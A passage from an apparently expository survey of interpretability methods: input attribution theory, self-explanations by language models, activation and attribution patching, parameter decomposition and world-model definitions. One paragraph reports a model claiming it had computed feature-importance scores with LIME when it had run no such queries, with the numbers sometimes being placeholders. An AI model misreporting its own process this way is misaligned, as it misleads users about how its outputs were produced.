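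The tests can also be too easy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can score well on them, and that randomising from the top down tends to preserve which channels have large activations, so even a good method's maps should change only to a limited extent. Researchers still run the tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats randomisation as a complementary diagnostic and reports that one method, SplitLRP, ranked pixels almost identically after the last three layers were randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one common similarity measure because it can stay deceptively high. Passing the tests shows that a method's scores depend on the parameters, but not what can be concluded from those scores about behaviour.

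### From contribution to dependence

The second step fails even for methods with exact definitions. Integrated Gradients gave the input of $1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$ a score of 1 at $x = 2$, yet the output stays the same as $x$ varies between 1 and 3. An input can also score 0 when changing it does affect the output. The function $x(2 - x)$ equals 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, so with baseline 0 the score at $x = 2$ is 0. But the slope there is −2, so a small increase in $x$ lowers the output.

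Bilodeau and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general theorem. They consider a user who wants to know the model's *counterfactual behaviour*, meaning its outputs when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. The user has two hypotheses. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ be the sets of models that fit each one. The user looks only at the attribution $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$, where $\mu$ is the baseline, and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability $h(\Phi)$ between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe how well this works:

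$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f, \mu, x)).$$

*Specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. The symbol "inf" means that each is the worst case over all models in the set. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with a fixed probability $\tau$ gets a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1.

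The theorem makes two assumptions. One is that the feature can take a continuous range of values extending beyond the neighbourhood of size $\delta$, and that the baseline puts some probability on that outer part of the range. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours in question, it must include the models that behave that way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. Networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) meet this condition if they are large enough, because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces. Under these assumptions, every complete and linear attribution method and every rule $h$ satisfy

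$$\text{Spec}(h) \leq 1 - \text{Sens}(h).$$

In the worst case, then, the user does no better than someone who guesses.

The loan example shows how the proof works. Suppose income is measured on a scale that puts the applicant at 0 and a single baseline applicant at 3, and we ask about changes of up to 1 in either direction. Both models use only income. Between −1 and 1, model A outputs $x$ and model B outputs $-x$, so more income helps the applicant under A and hurts under B. Between 1 and the baseline, A's output falls linearly from 1 to 0, and B's rises linearly from −1 to 0.

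Both models output 0 for the applicant and the baseline, so by completeness income gets a score of 0 in both cases. Every other feature also gets 0. If we redraw both lines to end at −10, income gets a score of 10 in both cases. The applicant sees the same attribution whichever model the bank uses, and so cannot tell which one it is.

The general proof uses the same construction for any two local behaviours. Each model follows a straight line outside the neighbourhood, with the slope set so that the average output on the baseline gives any desired score. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can then have the same attribution. If the user's rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability $p$ given that attribution, its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$, which gives the bound. Changing the slope can also give different scores to models that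 behave identically near the input.

The theorem applies to two practical questions. In *algorithmic recourse*, an applicant wants to know which change would improve the outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a simple version, in which the applicant must determine whether the average output is higher just above a feature's current value or just below it. In *spurious-feature detection*, a user wants to know whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The user must distinguish a model whose output stays constant when the feature changes from one whose output changes by at least some amount $\varepsilon$.

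### How often the worst case happens

The theorem proves that misleading pairs of models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. To see what happens on average, Bilodeau and colleagues first studied a family far too simple for the theorem to cover, $f(x) = a x^n - x$ with a fixed $n \geq 2$ and a random $a$ drawn from the standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the slope is $na - 1$. If the baseline has mean 0 and the average of $X^n$ on it is $m$, the score is $a(1 - m) - 1$. The slope and the score have opposite signs whenever

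$$\frac{1}{n} < a < \frac{1}{1 - m}.$$

When $m$ is between 1/2 and 1, this range always includes the values from 1/2 to 2, and a normal variable falls between those values about 29% of the time. The sign of the score therefore gives the wrong direction of change for more than a quarter of these models.

The calculation requires the baseline to have mean 0, which the proposition does not state. If the baseline is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, the score becomes $(a - 1)/4$. For $n = 2$, the score then has the wrong sign only when $a$ lies between 1/2 and 1, about 15% of the time. The example still shows that simple models can mislead, but the error rate depends on the baseline.

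Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. To measure each feature's actual effect, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They checked how well the attributions predicted these effects. For recourse, a score above some threshold counted as a prediction that increasing the feature would raise the output. For spurious features, they used the score's absolute value. They tried 40 thresholds for each task, so a bad choice of threshold can't explain the results.

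On the five tabular datasets, which included credit approval and the origin of wines, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on small tables are often simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

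On the three image datasets, all the methods performed close to chance. But each "feature" was a single pixel, and the experiment sampled ten pixels at a time. One pixel probably has little effect on most image classifiers, so the result is stronger evidence against drawing conclusions about individual pixels than against using an attribution map to find a suspicious region.

### Simple models, small changes and more queries

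One reply is that the theorem assumes a rich class of models, while users often know enough about their model to narrow that class. If the model is linear, for example, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out how much prior knowledge is necessary for tabular data. Their user starts with a class of possible models, discards those that disagree with the observed prediction, and then uses the explanation to rule out more. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions on other inputs that was possible before it.

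Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep the functions can be. They become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change. SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited. SHAP scores at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate tiny regions around any other inputs and assign them any predictions without changing the scores. More explanations don't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of them.

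This is a strict standard, since it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A user who has reason to think that wildly irregular models are unlikely could still learn something from a score, but the explanation doesn't supply that reason. Günther and colleagues suggest that whoever provides an explanation should also say how complex or stable the model is. For our applicant, a guarantee that the bank's model cannot change direction within a given range of incomes would be more useful than a more precise score.

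Even with a simple model, users should be careful when comparing features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In a simulation where two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome, their order flipped about half the time, which is reasonable for a tie. But when the effects differed slightly, ordinary SHAP still flipped the order in about 48% of cases, and a variant meant to respect causal effects did so in about 34%.

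Another reply is to ask only about very small changes, for which the gradient should be reliable. For any one smooth model, this follows from the definition of a slope. Bilodeau and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single distance works for a whole class of models, which cannot be true without a limit on curvature. For example, the function $c x^2$ has slope 0 at $x = 0$ for every $c$, but at any fixed distance from 0, a large enough $c$ makes the output change as much as we like. This agrees with what Günther and colleagues found about gradients.

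The most practical reply is to run the model again. If we want to know whether the output changes when income rises by up to $\delta$, we can try some incomes in that range. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of income, and that somewhere in the range it differs from the original by at least $\varepsilon$. It must then differ from the original over a stretch at least $\varepsilon / L$ long. A random query lands in that stretch with probability at least $\varepsilon / (L\delta)$, so the chance that $n$ queries all miss it is at most

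$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, eleven queries find the change more than 90% of the time and never produce a false positive. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, and they note that the impossibility result for complete and linear attributions still holds when there is a limit on how fast models can change. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would give the same 90% detection rate.

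### Changing the feature, and finding a bad cue

Even if the output depends on a feature near the input, the third step may fail because the change someone has in mind may be larger than the neighbourhood, or other features may change along with it. For example, each input of OR gets a score of 1/2 at $(1,1)$, although removing either one alone has no effect.

A broader objection to attributions doesn't rest on any theorem. An attribution describes how a model handled an input that somebody already had. If the model will behave badly only on kinds of input nobody has examined, the scores for familiar inputs may not reveal this, just as the attribution for RRRR could not distinguish the walker's two networks. And if a model relies on a bad cue in familiar inputs, someone might find the cue without any attribution by looking carefully at the model's test examples.

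An input attribution can reveal a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant cue that people might miss from its test results. High accuracy on held-out posts had hidden the religion classifier's dependence on words such as "Posting" until LIME exposed it. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They then showed 27 students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. From these predictions alone, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 still trusted the classifier.

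In these cases the cue was present in the inputs that people examined, and they could check their suspicion by other means. For example, they could check the score for "Posting" by counting the word in the training posts. A high score can prompt such a check. A low score is much less useful, because people may be tempted not to check, and the theorem shows that a model can respond strongly to a feature whose score is zero. The conclusion about the cancer trials is therefore riskier than the one about the newsgroup posts.

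### Training a model to fit its explanations

If attributions fail because nothing in training makes them predict the effects of changes, a developer could try to build that property in. This is the approach of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call an attribution *faithful* if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict what the interventions do. If $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change in the logit of token $y$ that the scores imply, and $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change observed when somebody runs the altered model or input, then

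$$\big|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y\big| \leq \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. *Validity* requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations that the interventions produce. Gradients can fail on agreement, because a slope need not predict the effect of deleting a word. Methods that create impossible inputs, like the walker's illegal walks, can fail on validity.

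Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. A masked position is therefore a familiar input, and it provides a natural baseline for a missing token. The score of token $i$ is the drop in the logit when a mask replaces it:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

The model also passes its final representation through a layer of labelled concepts. The logit is the sum of the contributions from each concept, plus a remainder, so the contributions predict exactly how the logit changes when someone edits a concept in that layer. This design seems to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B scored within roughly 10% of the average of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

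The guarantees cover only the interventions that the developers chose. Each $\alpha_i$ equals the effect of masking token $i$ by definition, but the scores need not predict what happens when two tokens are masked together. For AND, the two single-removal scores add up to 2, while removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. Masking a word hides it from the model, so the scores also need not predict what happens when the word is changed. If a prompt gives a patient's age twice, masking one mention may have almost no effect, whereas changing the age could reverse the answer.

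Even when a model's output is an exact sum over concepts, the concepts' labels can mislead a reader. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The scores would correctly predict the effect of editing the concept, but a reader who relied on the label would misunderstand what the edit had changed. They therefore add further conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable, including accurate labels and concepts that account for a large enough share of the output.

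### Explanations that models write themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the earlier prediction test, known as *counterfactual simulatability*, to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about people described in well-known datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then each predicted its answer for a similar person, once with the explanation and once without. The similar people differed from the originals in at most two features, and came from the same datasets to avoid impossible combinations of features.

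A raw improvement in accuracy is hard to compare between models, since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

This *normalised simulatability gain* is 1 if the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make it worse. It ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

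To test whether any sensible explanation would produce some of this gain, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from between 30% and 36%. This suggests that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders cannot infer from a single answer, but that most of the benefit comes from a plausible account of how a model might reason about such a case.

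Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Explanations can improve prediction on average and still fail like this, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on a single explanation.

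Models explain their answers less well when they have to score how much each part of the input mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether pairs of database records described the same thing, such as the same camera. The models also had to score the importance of each field or word and propose a change that would reverse their answer. To test the scores, the researchers removed the features rated most important and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On this measure, where lower is better, the models' own scores for whole fields rated between 0.15 and 0.32, while methods that derived scores by altering the records and querying the model again stayed below 0.1. The models' proposed changes to fields reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the querying methods.

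Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, which would have required many further queries that it never made, and in several replies it said that the numbers were placeholders. This is compatible with the results of Mayne and colleagues, because a written reason can improve an observer's guesses without accurately measuring each feature's effect.

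Poor attribution scores can still help narrow the search for an explanation. Teofili and colleagues collected the features that a model named most often under three different prompts, then altered mainly those features and checked how the model responded. The explanations were almost as good as those from the full search and used between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens.

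## How credit is assigned to parameters and components

To repair a language model's mistake, a developer needs to know which part of the network caused it, and scores for the words of the prompt don't identify that part. The candidates are the network's *components*, such as neurons, attention heads and whole layers, and the parameters inside them. Nearly all of them are used on every input, so in one sense they all produced the output. To credit one head, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if its activation had been different. The score depends on the alternative we choose, as it does for input features.

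### Removing and replacing activations

Let $a$ be a component's activation on some prompt, and let $M(a)$ be a number that summarises the output, such as the logit of one token minus the logit of another. We can put another value in place of $a$ and let the later layers run as usual. *Ablation* uses zero, and measures

$$M(a) - M(0).$$

Zero can be a strange value to substitute for a component's output. A head that outputs the same large value on every prompt carries no information about the prompt, but setting its output to zero may still badly disrupt the model's, because the later layers were trained with that value present. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average output over a dataset, which would give this head no credit.

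*Activation patching* takes the substitute from a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations also reflect that the sentence is in English and states a fact about a place, and ablation may disturb any of this. To trace the landmark alone, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the component's activation $a'$, and inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. The effect is

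$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

If $M$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", a large drop means the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead identify components that carry information about the language. A component that has the same activation on both prompts gets no credit, even if the model could not answer without it.

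The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose that heads A and B feed a third component, which computes the AND of their signals. Inserting a wrong activation for either head into a good run breaks the answer, so patching in this direction finds both heads. Inserting the right activation for just one of them into a bad run does not restore the answer, so patching in that direction finds neither. If the third component computes OR, the results are reversed. Patching into a good run shows which components are necessary for the answer, and patching into a bad run shows which are sufficient to restore it.

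### Parts that can stand in for each other

The OR case is awkward because a network can contain spare parts. Take

$$y = \min(1,\; w_1 x + w_2 x)$$

with $x$ and both weights equal to 1. The sum is 2, so $y = 1$. Setting either weight to 0 leaves a sum of 1 and the same output, so ablation gives both weights a score of 0. Yet setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. The gradient for each weight is also 0, because the output is flat when the sum is 2. Shapley values, with both weights absent as the baseline, give $(1/2, 1/2)$, as they did for OR. To discover the redundancy we have to remove the weights together, and even GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads to try.

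Real models can compensate for removed components. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary" with the help of a few *name mover* heads, which copy the name to the output. When researchers remove these heads, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of a larger model in which compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation across model sizes and families. Because the compensation is partial, ablation usually still detects the main heads, but it can miss the backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking by single ablations placed the eight known backup heads above other heads only 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were removed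 raised this to 94%.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads already oppose the main ones in the intact model, so some of what looks like repair may not be a reaction to damage. For example, suppose one head adds 10 points to the correct answer's logit, and another subtracts 30% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first head lowers the logit by 7 points rather than 10, because the second head's 3-point subtraction disappears too. Those 3 points can be mistaken for the contribution of a backup head.

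### Estimating the effect from a slope

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which quickly becomes too expensive in a large model. *Attribution patching* replaces these runs with one backward pass that computes all the gradients, and multiplies each gradient by the change in activation:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a).$$

This is a first-order approximation to $\Delta$, and it fails in the same cases as gradient attributions of inputs. For the function $1 - \max(1 - a, 0)$, which is flat above $a = 1$, it gives 0 for a patch from 2 to 0, when the true drop is 1. The same problem occurs in practice when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. Small changes then hardly matter, though a large change could move the attention elsewhere. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching misses many components for this reason, and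 greatly reduces the number missed by recomputing the attention exactly and approximating only what follows.

Attribution patching's estimates can differ substantially from true patching effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two for connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. One GPT-2 head, known to detect repeated names, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

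Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of the later layers. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$,

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Adding the quadratic term moved the misplaced head up to 12th. But on one task, where the changes in activation were unusually large, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting at each one reduced the error to 18%. Steps help for the same reason that Integrated Gradients does. On the flat function, a single correction still gives an estimated drop of 0, while five steps of 0.4 give 0.8.

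Attribution patching is best for making a shortlist of components, which a researcher can then check by real patching. But a component may be left off the shortlist if the estimate wrongly scores it near zero. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging components whose quadratic term is large relative to the estimate. In one model, this flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

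### Weights with no fixed scale

Scores for weights bring a further difficulty, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. Consider

$$y = v \cdot \text{relu}(w x),$$

a single ReLU with one weight on each side. If we multiply $w$ by a positive number $c$ and divide $v$ by $c$, the output is unchanged for every $x$. Let $v$, $w$ and $x$ all be 1, so that the gradient for $w$ is $vx = 1$. With $c = 10$, the weights become $w = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, and the gradient for $w$ falls to 0.1, while the gradient for $v$ rises from 1 to 10. Anyone who ranked the weights by gradient would conclude that $v$ had become a hundred times as important as $w$, in a network that does exactly what it did before.

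Multiplying each weight by its gradient solves this problem. The score for $w$ is 1 both before the change ($1 \times 1$) and after it ($10 \times 0.1$), and the score for $v$ also stays at 1. This product estimates, to first order, how much the output would fall if we set the weight to 0, so it is attribution patching applied to a parameter. The two scores add up to 2 for an output of 1, as the gradient scores did for AND.

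The product of weight and gradient can still change when a network is rewritten without changing its function. This can happen when there is no relu between two layers, as between the value and output matrices of an attention head. Suppose the first layer computes $h_1 = w_1 x$ and $h_2 = w_2 x$, with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $x$ all equal to 1, and the output is $y = h_1$. Weight times gradient gives $w_1$ a score of 1 and $w_2$ a score of 0. If the first position stores $h_1 - h_2$ instead, and the output is the sum of the two positions, the function is the same. But the first weight is now 0 and the second is 1, so the second gets all the credit. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that a description unaffected by such rewritings would be a better starting point for reverse engineering.

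### Writing the weights as a sum

If single weights are poor units, perhaps neurons or heads would be better. But Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that many neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and that one computation may be spread over many of them. *Parameter decomposition* tries to learn the units from the network itself. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the parameters $\theta$ as one long vector and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length:

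$$\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

A network's parameters can be written as a sum of components in infinitely many ways, so two further requirements narrow the choice. Reproducing the network's output on any given input should require as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Those weights could form a single component, needed only when the model uses that fact.

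APD estimates each component's importance from gradients, keeps the highest-scoring components, and trains their sum to reproduce the original network's output. It was tested on small networks whose mechanisms were thought to be known. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Only a few features are present at a time, so each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding feature is present. APD recovered the direction of all five columns almost exactly, but made them about 10% too short. Standard matrix factorisation could have found at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows.

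APD had inherited the weaknesses of gradient attribution, however, and the user had to guess how many components each input needed. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with ablation. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents*,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each one reads a single number from its input along the direction $v_c$ and writes it out along $u_c$. A small auxiliary network predicts the *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays in place. One with importance 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with the others. A second penalty pushes all the importances towards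 0.

SPD recovered the five columns at very nearly their correct length. On another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, its results differed from APD's. Both methods found 100 components in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 components, whereas SPD treated it as a single block of 50 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to a badly chosen setting in APD, and SPD's result fits the network's weights more closely. But they had not been sure beforehand which answer was right, so even a toy model may not have an undisputed answer to check a method against.

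The definition of causal importance also does not determine how to divide credit among redundant parts. If we treat $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the earlier example as separate subcomponents, the altered output is $\min(1, m_1 + m_2)$, which stays at 1 whenever the two importances add up to at least 1. So $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ all pass the test, and a method that favours few active parts must choose arbitrarily between the first two.

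### From toy models to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one that was active only on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely but had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the link from athlete to sport and left the reverse link intact. Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores the fact. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because work they cite shows that a fact can be edited at a place where the network does not store it.

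Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed all of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Their method, VPD, goes beyond random removals by using an optimiser to search for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. They illustrate why a strict test is needed with a decomposition that invents a separate component for every training example. Using the right component each time would reproduce every output perfectly, but the result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. Requiring the model to preserve its output when other components are partly present rules this out.

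The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many had recognisable roles. For instance, one in an attention layer responded to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance gave a prediction loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the description leaves out much of what the model learned.

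A short list of the parts responsible for an output can easily mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 when everything else was removed. Some carry the information that the princess is female, and the others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. But an optimiser trying to lower the probability could push it below 0.0005 by choosing which of the other subcomponents to put back, and how strongly. A set chosen to withstand such tests had 150 subcomponents, and the optimiser could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, but in the full model other subcomponents have to suppress computations that favour different words.

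The decomposition as a whole is also fragile. Its outputs diverge moderately from the original model's after 20 steps of the adversarial search and completely after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition must survive every attack, since an optimiser can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice. However, they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

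It is unclear whether VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out among five text samples, four of which activated the same subcomponent. Random guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, but 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Their own method ties each component to a pattern in the activations and trains it to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 on the same three models. On Qwen-3-8B, removing this method's components to change one chosen pattern was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, while VPD did no better than random.

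These results come from the developers of a rival method, and VPD may need different settings on larger models. Cao and colleagues also drop the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because they found it had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their components are easier to recognise and edit, but their method does not guard against convenient but false explanations the way VPD was designed to.

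### Crediting the training data

Parameters come from training, so one can also ask which training examples an output depended on. *Influence functions*, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the early attribution methods, estimate how a model would change if it were retrained without one example. With $n$ training examples, removing example $z$ changes the parameters by approximately $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$, where $L$ is the loss on that example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying this by the gradient of an output gives the estimated change in the output. For example, suppose a model outputs the average of ten numbers, which is 5. If one of the numbers is 15, the estimated drop in the output from removing it is 1, and the true drop is about 1.11. For large networks, researchers have to approximate $H^{-1}$. Redundancy is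 again a problem, because if the data contain two copies of an example, removing one may change very little.

### Knowing where without knowing what

Even a complete and correct list of the weights responsible for an output would show only where the computation happens, not what the numbers passing through those weights represent. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat dividing a network into parts and describing what the parts do as separate steps, each of which can go wrong. For example, one subcomponent that helps predict "her" is active on women's names, but also in various other contexts, including some scientific ones. The label "female" comes from a person's interpretation of the texts that activate the subcomponent, not from an ablation score.

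Causal evidence is also limited. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse more often, that establishes an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal or that the same change would work against a new kind of attack.

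Suppose that ablating one layer of a network trained on the five-square walks makes it allow the illegal R after RRRR. The layer may compute the walker's square, or it may only check the last four moves, as the simpler network did. Its ablation score would be the same in either case, and we couldn't tell which quantity it computes from a perfect list of its weights alone. To find out, we would have to compare its activations across walks that end on the same square, such as RRRR and RRLRRR.

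## What it means for a network to contain a world model

Even if we can work out the walker's square from a network's activations on every walk we check, the network may not have a model of the row of squares. The simpler network, which checks only the last four moves, could pass this test too, because its earliest activations encode every move, and anyone who has all the moves can work out the square. A useful definition of a world model has to exclude such cases. Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg wrote theirs with this problem in mind.

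### Two routes to the same state

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The *world* $W$ is a real living room with the robot in it. A camera turns the world into an input through an observation function $\alpha: W \to X$. A network $f: X \to Y$ turns the camera image into commands for the motors. If we cut the network at some layer, it splits into $f_1: X \to Z$, which computes the activations at the cut, and $f_2: Z \to Y$, which computes the output from them. In a transformer, $Z$ has to include the activations at every token position, because otherwise information could get around the cut.

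The world model $M$ is a set of simplified states, such as positions on a floor plan. There are two ways to get to it. A person with a tape measure can go directly from the room to the floor plan, which is a function $\varphi_1: W \to M$. Or a researcher can read the position from the network's activations, using a function $g: Z \to M$. The activations contain the world model if both routes always give the same answer:

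$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W.$$

Mathematicians draw this as a diagram and say that it *commutes*, meaning that both paths from $W$ to $M$ have the same result:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y \\ {\scriptstyle \alpha}\uparrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle g} & & \\ W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi_1\;} & M & & \end{array}$$

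Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must be simple. If $g$ could be any function, it might compute the state of the world itself, for instance by counting the moves in a walk. If $\varphi_1$ could be any function, we could pick an arbitrary $g$ and define the "state of the world" as its output. Researchers usually require $g$ to be linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results.

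For the walker, $W$ is the set of walks together with the squares they visit, $\alpha$ records only the moves, and $\varphi_1$ picks out the current square. The network meets the basic definition if a linear function of its activations gives the number of that square.

### When the input already contains the state

Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. The walker's square fails this condition for linear functions. In a legal walk every R adds 1 to the square and every L subtracts 1, so

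$$\text{square} = 1 + (\text{number of Rs}) - (\text{number of Ls}).$$

For RRLRRR this gives $1 + 5 - 1 = 5$. Networks usually receive each move as a short list of numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, and the formula is linear in those numbers. A linear probe that reads the square perfectly from the activations would therefore show only that the network preserves the information in its input.

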